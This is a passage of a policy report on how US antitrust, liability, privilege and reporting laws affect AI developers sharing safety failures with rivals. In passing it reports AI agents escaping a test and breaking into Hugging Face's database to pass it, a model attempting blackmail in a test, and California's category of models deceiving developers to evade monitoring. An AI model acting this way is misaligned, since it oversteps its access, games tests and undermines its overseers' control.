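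### Asking the agencies about a particular plan

While they wait for general guidelines, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about their own plan. They must apply in writing before they begin, supply the relevant documents and answer any follow-up questions. The department can reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, that it will sue if the companies go ahead, or that it declines to state its intentions. It makes the request and its reply public, and later releases the supporting documents unless the companies show good reason to keep them confidential.

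A favorable letter describes only the department's present intention, so the department can still sue later. However, according to its regulation on these letters, the department has never brought a criminal case over a plan it had cleared when the company had disclosed everything. The letter therefore protects a company well against prosecution but less well against a civil suit by the government.

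The FTC offers similar guidance through advisory opinions. The commission itself issues one when a plan raises a substantial or novel legal question or is of significant public interest, as an AI safety exchange probably would. If the commission later withdraws an opinion, it will not take action against a company that disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stops promptly when told to. FTC staff can also give advice, but their advice does not bind the commissioners.

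Ordinary reviews take months. Avanci, a company that licenses patents for wireless technology, asked the Justice Department about a new licensing platform in November 2019 and received a favorable letter in July 2020.

The agencies moved much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 24, 2020, they promised to answer requests related to public health within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. By April 4 the Justice Department had cleared five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to cooperate on supplying protective equipment and medicines. In July it cleared six drug companies to exchange information about their capacity to manufacture antibody treatments.

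These letters show that delay depends partly on priorities, but AI developers could not count on the same treatment. The distributors were working closely with federal emergency officials, and both groups wanted to increase supply in a shortage. Antitrust enforcers find a plan to increase supply easier to approve than a plan to hold back a product.

Even seven days is too long for an urgent warning, but companies would not need a new letter each time. They could ask the department to review a permanent channel, with rules about who may use it and what they may discuss, and then send each warning the same day. In 2000, the department cleared a similar program for electricity companies to exchange cybersecurity information, relying on rules that kept prices, purchasing and future products out of the discussions. The pump engineer could use such a channel without first asking a lawyer for a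 full antitrust analysis.

No frontier developer seemed to have requested a business review when Felstead wrote in November 2025. He suggested that developers might fear an investigation, or a refusal to answer that would leave them more uncertain. He proposed that the department invite them to apply. A senior US official has since said that enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The apparent lack of requests is some reason to doubt that legal uncertainty is the main thing stopping developers from sharing, since the review procedure is designed to reduce it.

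### Joint research and technical standards

Schnabel and Crane want a statute because agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, but Congress has already passed one for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which extended a 1984 law, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason in suits under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws.

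The Act also lets the participants limit what they might have to pay. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they send both agencies a notice that names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The agencies do not have to approve it, and a short description appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. After that, a plaintiff who wins a suit over conduct the notice covers can recover only actual losses, not treble damages. A winning defendant can also recover its legal fees in some cases.

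The Act defines a joint venture broadly, to include experiments, testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. If the pump developer and four rivals signed a contract to test one another's permission checks and share the results, they would probably qualify. An engineer who telephoned a rival without such a contract might not, because the Act's rule protects people who are "making or performing a contract". The definition excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product or divide up a market, as well as exchanges of price and cost information that the venture does not reasonably need.

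A joint decision to keep hospital products off the market would therefore fall outside the Act. Felstead wants Congress to amend the Act to permit pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. Companies would have to use a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. His amendment would be narrower than a general exemption, but it would still need a vote in Congress.

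Standard-setting bodies offer another route, which one member of the Chamber's panel recommended for AI safety. Developers could help write a common test for dangerous abilities or a common format for incident reports, and each could then decide whether to use it. Under the 1993 Act, as Congress amended it in 2004, courts judge a standards body under the rule of reason and, once the body has notified the agencies, can hold it liable only for actual losses. To qualify, the body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, seek consensus and allow appeals, a process that often takes years. The protection covers only the body itself, so the companies on its committees can still face treble damages.

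Felstead considers a more ambitious arrangement, in which every developer hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause some of its own work if any developer's model fails a safety test. He warns that a court could see these separate promises as a joint restriction on output. Independent, objective tests would strengthen the argument for applying the rule of reason. He leaves open whether the auditor could qualify as a standards body.

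### Private lawsuits

*Buist* shows that the companies can be sued even if they put little in writing. According to Stan, the consumers based their complaint on public statements and press reports, without any leaked documents. They say an agreement to slow AI development reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, or object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

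A business review letter might have helped the defendants, though it would not have blocked this suit. The consumers treat the companies' decision to proceed without a waiver as proof of intent. That would be harder to argue if the companies had first described their plan to the Justice Department and kept to the limits it had reviewed.

But the consumers are suing over an alleged slowdown, so their case is little evidence of the risk of sending a rival a technical warning. Agency guidance could remove much of the doubt about such warnings but less of the doubt about joint delays. One of the Chamber's respondents cited a 1978 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. If that ruling applies to joint delays, the agencies could promise not to sue developers who agreed to delay a dangerous model,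 but they could not make the agreement lawful.

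## The case for compulsory disclosure without new shields

Some critics of the Schiff–Banks bill oppose any new legal protection for AI developers and would make them report serious failures. They argue that an antitrust exemption could help the largest developers coordinate against their own customers and smaller rivals, and that a privilege for safety reports could hide evidence from injured people and the public. A person can hold either objection without the other, and few people in the 2026 dispute hold the whole position. The Trump administration, for example, opposes an exemption but also resists new regulation.

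### The fear of a cartel

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, was the first official to respond publicly to the companies' request for an exemption. Godoy (2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*) reported his remarks at Georgetown University on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay appeared. Ferguson gave them as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He was alarmed that companies wanted new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He called the regulations "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

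Each request could make the other more valuable. If five leading developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they could spend less on training and keep selling their current ones, but a startup outside the agreement might use the time to overtake them. Rules that only a large company can afford to follow would remove that threat. Ferguson can hold this view and still favor clear guidance, as he did in his 2024 dissent.

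The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, telling the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The column, which its author says Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, also argues that a dominant developer might prefer audits to liability, because a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while liability grows with the harm a product does.

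The administration also accuses the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies requested. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Law360 describes a broad exemption, sought from both Congress and federal regulators, that would let companies slow development together. A narrow waiver might cover the pump engineer's call to a rival, while a broad exemption could also cover a joint decision about when to release a new product.

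Critics see the same mixture of motives in the debate over open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both companies warn policymakers about the risks of powerful open models and sell closed ones, so they stand to gain if governments restrict open models. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), Barrett calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" and objects that the executives talk about an existential threat as though somebody else had to prevent it.

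In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But they also propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies until the federal government provides better leadership. In practice, this puts them close to the people who want guidance under existing law. The Justice Department has also left room for cooperation. In April 2026 its acting antitrust chief, Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. He would not comment on the companies' reported work against distillation, but said the department monitors that kind of activity.

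None of these remarks proves that the companies want a cartel, because an executive who sincerely feared the technology would make the same request as one who wanted to protect profits. The critics have better evidence from other industries, where companies have used cooperation on a public hazard to avoid competing.

### The car makers' agreement on pollution controls

In the 1950s the largest US car makers began a joint program to reduce vehicle pollution, which they presented as cooperation in the public interest. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices without royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that the companies had used the program to stop competing on pollution control.

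According to the government's complaint, the car makers had agreed to install new devices only on a date they all accepted, so that none would gain an advantage by moving first. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent suppliers, and the car makers fitted their own controls to the 1966 models.

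The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents on the devices royalty-free. It also restricted exchanges of confidential technical information.

Frontier developers could do something similar with the faulty permission check. Suppose five companies learn of the fault and agree to release their repairs on the same day, so that none can advertise a safer product before the others. They could call the agreement an orderly response to a safety problem, but customers would get the repairs later than if the companies had competed to finish them.

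The comparison is weaker when developers jointly delay a dangerous model. The car makers allegedly delayed equipment that protected the public, whereas the developers say they would delay the source of the danger. The government also never had to prove its allegations. The decree illustrates a drawback of strict enforcement, because its limits on exchanging technical information could have obstructed useful research as well as collusion. The case is a good reason to distrust agreements on release dates, but a much weaker reason to distrust a warning from one engineer to another.

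### Evidence for injured people

The second objection is that under a privilege for safety analysis, the patient's lawyers might never learn that the engineer's colleague gave a warning in the spring. They would want the engineer's report chiefly because it mentions that warning, which would help them show that the developer knew of the danger and released the product anyway. Such proof can decide whether a jury awards punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant.

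General Motors' defective ignition switches show what a lawsuit can uncover. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet Cobalt slipped out of position. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer compared the switch from her car with a newer one. He found that the design had changed without a new part number. In a 2013 deposition, the GM engineer responsible for the switch denied knowing of the change. GM began recalling cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

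US law already required car makers to tell the federal safety regulator about a defect within five working days of identifying it. GM missed that deadline, and in 2014 it agreed to pay a $35 million penalty, then the legal maximum. This history supports the critics of shields, because a private lawsuit exposed the defect when the reporting duty had not, but it also weakens the case for relying on a reporting duty alone.

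Groups that represent plaintiffs and consumers have defended access to this kind of evidence for decades. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the consumer group Public Citizen have supported the Sunshine in Litigation Act, which Congress has considered several times. The bill would require federal judges to weigh public health and safety before restricting the release of evidence about a hazard. Trial lawyers benefit financially when lawsuits are easier, but the public still has an interest in learning about dangerous products.

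### What Bessent refused

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's clearest statement on liability at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on September 15, when Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked him what the administration was doing about AI safety. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) quotes his answer that the government should not give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was to make developers "liable for what they build and generate" and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver.

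Bessent's description combined two requests. The waiver in Amodei's essay was for safety conversations between competitors, so it would have protected companies from antitrust claims but not from an injured patient's suit. OpenAI had separately supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm that AI causes, as FedScoop notes, and that bill is closer to what Bessent rejected. Someone could agree with him that developers should pay for the injuries they cause and still support an antitrust exemption for technical warnings.

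According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent repeated the point on CNBC the following week, saying that a "liability shield" would be good for the companies and bad for the public. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the company's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's database to pass it. He added that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". A company can slow down on its own without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but that does not answer Amodei's worry that it will lose its place to a less careful one.

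The White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Experts doubt, however, that existing US law covers harm by an agent that acts against its developer's wishes. Some members of Congress want to settle the question. At a hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promoted a planned bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). A week later, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

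If the administration wants the threat of damages to make developers careful, it has a reason to oppose a privilege for safety reports, because the privilege could keep evidence out of the lawsuits that the policy depends on. Bessent did not discuss such a privilege.

### Legal duties to report

Other critics think lawsuits come too late, because someone must usually be hurt first. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urges Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

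California, New York and the European Union have already enacted reporting duties. Illinois lawmakers have taken up SB 315, a bill to regulate frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers of models above a similar threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
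| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | Similar incidents | "Serious incidents" and possible corrective measures |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with a shorter limit for imminent danger | Without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
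| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a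 way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The incident report can be short. It must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in plain language and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Only these larger developers face the law's civil penalties, which partly addresses the worry that safety rules will put startups out of business. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, so people injured in an incident gain no new right to sue.

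The EU's legal duty to report is broader, and its deadlines come from a voluntary code. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise updates until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. A provider that doesn't sign must still report without undue delay.

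Federal law could override the state duties. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a presidential order cannot repeal a state statute, so the duties stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. SB 53 itself lets developers meet its reporting requirement by complying with a federal one that California accepts as equivalent.

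It is too early to say how much these duties have revealed. California must publish anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents each year, but only starting in January 2027. The state exempts the reports themselves from public-records requests.

### What the duties miss

Defenders of shields reply that a duty to report covers only the events that lawmakers thought to define. In the case of the first hospital's forty infusion pumps, nobody was hurt, so California's provision on loss of control would not apply. The provision on deception would apply only if the model had deceived its developer and raised the risk of a catastrophe. Once the patient at the second hospital was injured, the developer might have to report a loss of control, but that would be seven months after its engineer had explained the fault.

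Even the attack on Hugging Face might fall outside California's definition. Nobody appears to have died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke such behavior. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better.

The second part of the reply is that compulsion produces minimal reports. A company that fears a lawsuit can have its lawyers write two accurate sentences about the pumps, state the date and omit the colleague's warning. An engineer at another company would learn little from this report even if the state passed it on, and California's annual summary will not identify the developer. The engineer could learn much more from a voluntary call with the company's own engineers.

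Supporters of compulsory disclosure can answer that lawmakers chose these limits and can change them. A statute could require reports of near misses above a stated level of danger, and could require reports to cover causes as well as events. The EU code already does this partly. It calls for an analysis of the incident's root cause and for related patterns found in monitoring, which can include data on near misses. Under those terms, a report on the injured patient could also alert the regulator to the forty pumps, but only after the injury.

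Compulsory publication would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because a developer that publishes a warning as the law requires has not agreed to anything with its rivals. But attackers could also read a detailed account of an unrepaired fault. A regulator could receive the details first and publish them after the repair, but it would need enough technical staff to decide which other developers to warn in the meantime.

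Existing discovery rules let people check minimal reports, which is the best answer to the complaint about them. If the developer sends California two sentences about an injury while keeping a four-page analysis, the patient's lawyers may later obtain both and ask why the report to California left out the colleague's warning. A broad privilege would largely remove that check. But the check works only if the engineer writes the longer analysis, and the prospect of discovery gives the developer a reason to discourage it.

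## Whether fear of lawsuits keeps failures off paper

A developer has a financial reason to stop its engineers from writing a report if the report would add more to its expected damages than it would save. Suppose the four-page report on the infusion pumps would save the developer $1 million by preventing accidents, but there is a 10% chance that a plaintiff will obtain it and use it to win an extra $20 million. The report then adds $2 million to the developer's expected damages, so a developer that looks only at its own finances will tell the engineer not to write it.

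That calculation leaves out the effects on other people. The extra damages are a loss to the developer but not to society, because injured people receive the money. If four rivals could repair the same fault after reading the report, the report might prevent $5 million of harm in all, yet the developer would still be better off without it.

With other figures, the developer gains by writing the report. A report followed by a prompt repair can persuade a jury that the developer took care. If that cuts expected damages by $1.5 million, the report is worth $2.5 million against a cost of $2 million. The threat of sanctions for destroying evidence also gives developers a reason to keep existing records, but not to write new ones.

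The engineer could also describe the fault in a meeting instead of writing a report. If the meeting would prevent $800,000 in accident losses, a report would save only another $200,000, and even a small legal risk would outweigh that. The developer would lose little by relying on the meeting, but people who weren't there would lose much more because they would have no report to read.

### How mock jurors treat a risk analysis

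Car makers have a long history of losing lawsuits in which their own documents were used against them. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The victims' lawyers had an internal GM memo that put the value of preventing fatal fuel fires at no more than $2.40 a car. They said moving the fuel tank to a safer place would have cost $8.59 a car.

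In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked whether juries punish a company merely for having studied a risk. He gave each of almost 500 jury-eligible adults one of several versions of a case about a fatal defect in a car's electrical system. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 a car, and had chosen not to. It had since changed the design, and courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000. The participants read standard jury instructions and said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much.

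A sequel with 206 more people tried two further versions. The results below come from Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed costs against lives, valuing each life at the $800,000 that courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
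| Did the same with the federal safety regulator's figure of $3 million a life | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis, which the company said it never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Did an analysis and explained that similar studies had improved other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method fared worst. Viscusi guesses that jurors treated the $3 million figure as an amount their award should exceed. The last row supports the opposite force in the model, since a company that could explain its analysis did no worse than one that had no analysis.

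Even when the company stayed ignorant, 85% of participants wanted to punish it, and analysis mainly changed the size of the award. In every version, the company left the danger in place until people died, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would treat a developer that wrote a report and then repaired the fault. The pump engineer's report also puts no monetary value on a life. It seems closest to the staff engineer's unused study, because the developer had ignored a colleague's warning in the spring.

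In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted Viscusi's result for the sake of argument. But he pointed out that such simulations can reveal a bias without measuring its size in real trials, where jurors deliberate together. He also thought the participants might hold different values from an economist, in which case they were not making a mistake.

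The U.S. Supreme Court was warier in a 2008 case about punitive damages against Exxon. It declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research because Exxon had paid for part of it, according to the blog post *Exxon-tainted research?*. The Court's examples of that research included a book that reprints Viscusi's study. The Court did not find any error in the research.

Viscusi believes that such verdicts led car companies to stop doing analyses. As evidence he cites a 315-page report that GM commissioned on the ignition-switch recall. The report mentions no safety studies of the switch or of anything else. A confidential GM memo told staff to avoid "judgment words" in documents, including "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and even "safety". Another gave drivers of company cars examples of unhelpful comments, such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". GM classified the faulty switch as a matter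 of customer convenience.

The memos are good evidence that GM tried to control what its engineers wrote, but weaker evidence of why. Viscusi concedes that nobody knows whether fear of litigation caused GM's poor safety culture. The largest verdicts also tend to shrink. In the best-known early case, over the Ford Pinto, a judge cut the jury's award of punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million.

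### Lawyers who prefer no report

Better evidence comes from data breaches, where a court ruling changed the legal risk and researchers then asked lawyers how they responded. In 2020, a court ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report on a breach that had exposed the data of 106 million applicants. About 50 employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm had received the report, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). A district judge upheld the order on June 25, 2020 (National Law Review, *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*).

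*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers who handled breaches always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

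Several lawyers said the Capital One ruling had changed their practice. One used to get a written report in about three-quarters of cases and now went without one in at least that share. Another had not received a single report since the ruling, "because I tell them not to". These accounts come from memory rather than case counts, but the change they describe is in the direction the model predicts when written analysis loses its protection.

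Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer allowed no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers over whether the report could call a particular server vulnerable. Recommendations worried the lawyers most. If a report recommended nine improvements and the client made only three, a plaintiff could later point to the other six. The pump engineer's advice to hold back the next release creates the same risk.

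Many of the lawyers thought that investigators could give their advice orally, but investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person who hears the advice may soon leave the company. Technical staff also find it harder to get money for repairs without an outside expert's report to show their managers. In the model, oral advice is therefore a poorer substitute for a written report than the lawyers assume.

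Some of the lawyers interviewed, however, did ask for a full report when a company's defenses had been sound or when it needed to satisfy a regulator. One said he would do so when a breach had affected nobody, so that the company could learn from it without much risk that outsiders would see the report. This is encouraging for near misses, but it means that companies keep the best records of their least serious failures. It also assumes that no harm will follow a harmless incident, but in the pump case it did.

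Fear of discovery had much less effect before a breach. Lawyers sometimes toned down security assessments that were full of red warnings, but most interviewees thought companies would do these assessments anyway, because preventing an attack mattered far more than avoiding an awkward document.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot show how common each practice is or prove what caused it. They did not record the conversations because participants were uncomfortable with that, but one researcher took notes, and the team later sent its findings to everyone interviewed. The researchers also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger. Few breaches lead to lawsuits and fewer reach discovery, while a law firm that persuades clients to worry about privilege gets to run the investigation. Lawyers' financial interests may therefore discourage an engineer from writing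 a report as much as the law itself does.

### Court records from Google and Meta

Interviews depend on what people choose to admit, a problem that court records avoid. But court records have their own bias, because they reveal only failed attempts to keep things off paper.

The clearest case is Google, which warned employees in a 2008 memo to be careful about what they wrote and set its internal chat tool to delete messages by default. When the game company Epic sued over Google's app store in 2020, the tool was erasing most one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them. Google continued to leave that choice to employees after it had a legal duty to preserve evidence, and stopped only in February 2023.

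James Donato, the federal judge in California who heard Epic's case against Google, called this "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice". He told jurors in December 2023 that they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's case about Google's search engine, criticized how far the company went "to avoid creating a paper trail". Employees had added lawyers to emails that needed no legal advice, and Google had trained staff to avoid words that might interest antitrust enforcers. Mehta imposed no sanction, because he had found Google liable without the missing evidence.

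Google behaved as the model predicts, and for some 15 years it faced few consequences. Punishment for deleting chats came late, and the training on word choice broke no rule about preserving evidence. But Google was worried about antitrust cases, and the records do not show that its engineers stopped writing down product failures, which they need to describe in order to fix.

The District of Columbia is suing Meta over its platforms' alleged harm to teenagers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over four documents created between November 2022 and July 2023, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. She applied the crime-fraud exception, under which attorney-client privilege does not cover legal advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud.

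Williams found that Meta's lawyers had told its researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" their work, and had done so "to specifically limit Meta's potential liability". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* also reports Meta's reply that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions".

Judges disagree about whether such advice is improper. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District of Columbia's highest court declined to overturn Williams's ruling. It held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had filed a brief supporting Meta. Because that standard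 is so demanding, the court did not have to decide whether she was right.

Both sides accept that lawyers advised researchers about their work, and that matters more to the question of deterrence than which side was right. If Meta is correct that the discussions were routine, the practice is probably widespread. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief cites *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, a 2023 guide from an association of company lawyers.

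### Lawsuits against AI developers

There is little direct evidence on whether fear of lawsuits keeps AI developers from recording safety failures. As of early December 2026, no public court record appears to show a developer's lawyers telling engineers not to write down a safety failure. Many of the suits over harm by chatbots are recent, and the records that have attracted the most attention are users' conversations, as in the Tumbler Ridge cases. One of the first prominent suits, over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's chatbots, ended in a settlement in January 2026, before a trial could make the company's internal discussions public.

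The few internal records that have become public suggest that employees still write frankly. OpenAI's staff, for example, used Slack to discuss deleting pirated books, despite the obvious legal risks. In New Mexico's suit against Meta, filings made public in January 2026 included messages from child-safety staff who objected to plans for romantic chatbots. Meta said the state had picked its documents selectively. But these examples have the same bias as the Google and Meta records, because internal records released in a lawsuit cannot include warnings that people gave only in conversation.

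Developers also publish some unflattering results by choice, so fear of lawsuits clearly does not suppress everything. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test, and OpenAI and Anthropic later published their tests of each other's models. But these publications describe what a model did. A plaintiff would be most interested in the part of the pump report that shows what the developer's own people knew and when, and companies seldom publish that.

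### A privilege for self-criticism

A privilege might encourage candid analysis if discovery discourages it. Courts have considered this argument for more than 50 years, usually with little evidence of how people behave.

The self-critical analysis privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* in 1970. A plaintiff suing over a patient's death asked for the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed the hospital's care. A federal court in Washington, D.C., refused because the plaintiff had not shown an exceptional need for them. "Constructive professional criticism cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension," the judge wrote. He cited no study of whether doctors would stop talking. Some other courts applied the same reasoning to companies' reviews of their hiring practices, accidents and compliance with the law.

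In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court was much less receptive to a similar argument. Rosalie Tung, a business professor, said the university had denied her tenure because of her race, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates job discrimination, demanded the confidential reviews of her work and of male colleagues' work. The university argued that scholars would stop writing honest reviews if outsiders could read them.

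The Court unanimously rejected a privilege. Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities without creating one, and the justices thought the predicted loss of candor was speculative. They reasoned that some reviewers might become less frank, but others might support their criticisms with better examples. The case was not about corporate safety reviews, but lower courts have often cited it when declining to create new privileges.

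*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) is closer to the pump case. An injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee meetings from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ordered the company to produce them. The court said that even if the privilege existed, it would not protect routine safety reviews, because companies have strong reasons to conduct them anyway, including to avoid lawsuits. It distinguished these reviews from investigations after an accident, which a company might be more tempted to avoid. In 2000 the court said it had never recognized the privilege.

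The interviews about data breaches support the Ninth Circuit's distinction. Companies kept testing their security even though plaintiffs could obtain the results, but many avoided written reports after an incident. A privilege for a developer's routine tests would therefore hide evidence without producing many more tests. A privilege for incident reports, such as the pump report, is more likely to change what people write.

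### State privileges for environmental audits

In 1993 Oregon passed a law that made companies' internal audits of environmental compliance privileged, and more than 20 states passed similar laws over the next few years. Some of these laws also gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found, reported and corrected themselves. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges and instead offered lower penalties to companies that disclosed their own violations.

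The National Conference of State Legislatures evaluated the privilege laws in 1998 and found no significant effect on whether companies audited themselves or disclosed violations. Most large companies already audited themselves. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

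Penalties seem to matter more than secrecy. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that a facility was more likely to report its own violations under the EPA's disclosure program if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against it, and also if it had immunity from prosecution for what it reported. Companies came forward when they expected to be caught and could gain by reporting first. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that violations disclosed under the program tended to be less serious than those the EPA found itself, and many concerned paperwork.

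The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Environmental audits are mostly routine checks that companies would probably do even without a privilege. The state privileges were also incomplete. They did not bind federal courts in cases under federal environmental law, so companies could not rely on them if the EPA sued. A stronger privilege that covered only incident reports might have worked better, but no state's experience shows that it would.

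Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for data breaches that would cover only a company's response to an incident, whether or not a lawyer took part. The company would keep the privilege after showing its report to regulators, insurers or business partners. In exchange, it would have to publish standardized evidence about what had happened, which plaintiffs could use. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest barring plaintiffs from using the improvements a company makes after a breach as proof that its earlier security was inadequate. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs after an injury.

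In the pump example, such a law would let the engineer write all four pages and send them to four rivals. The injured patient's lawyers would get the published facts but not the report, so how much they learned would depend on which facts the law required. If it required only the faulty permission check and the forty dose limits, the colleague's warning could stay hidden.

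## What competition law allows rival AI developers to share

Even if the pump report were privileged, the engineer could still violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by sending it to four rivals. No US court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI safety information, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about information exchanges in the cardboard box and plasterboard industries, and about oil companies sharing salary data.

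Exchanging information can expose rivals to antitrust claims in two ways. Plaintiffs may use the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement to fix prices or limit output, which courts condemn under the per se rule. They may also challenge the exchange itself, because companies that know each other's plans can compete less without agreeing to do so. Courts judge that second claim under the rule of reason.

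### Boxes, plasterboard and salaries

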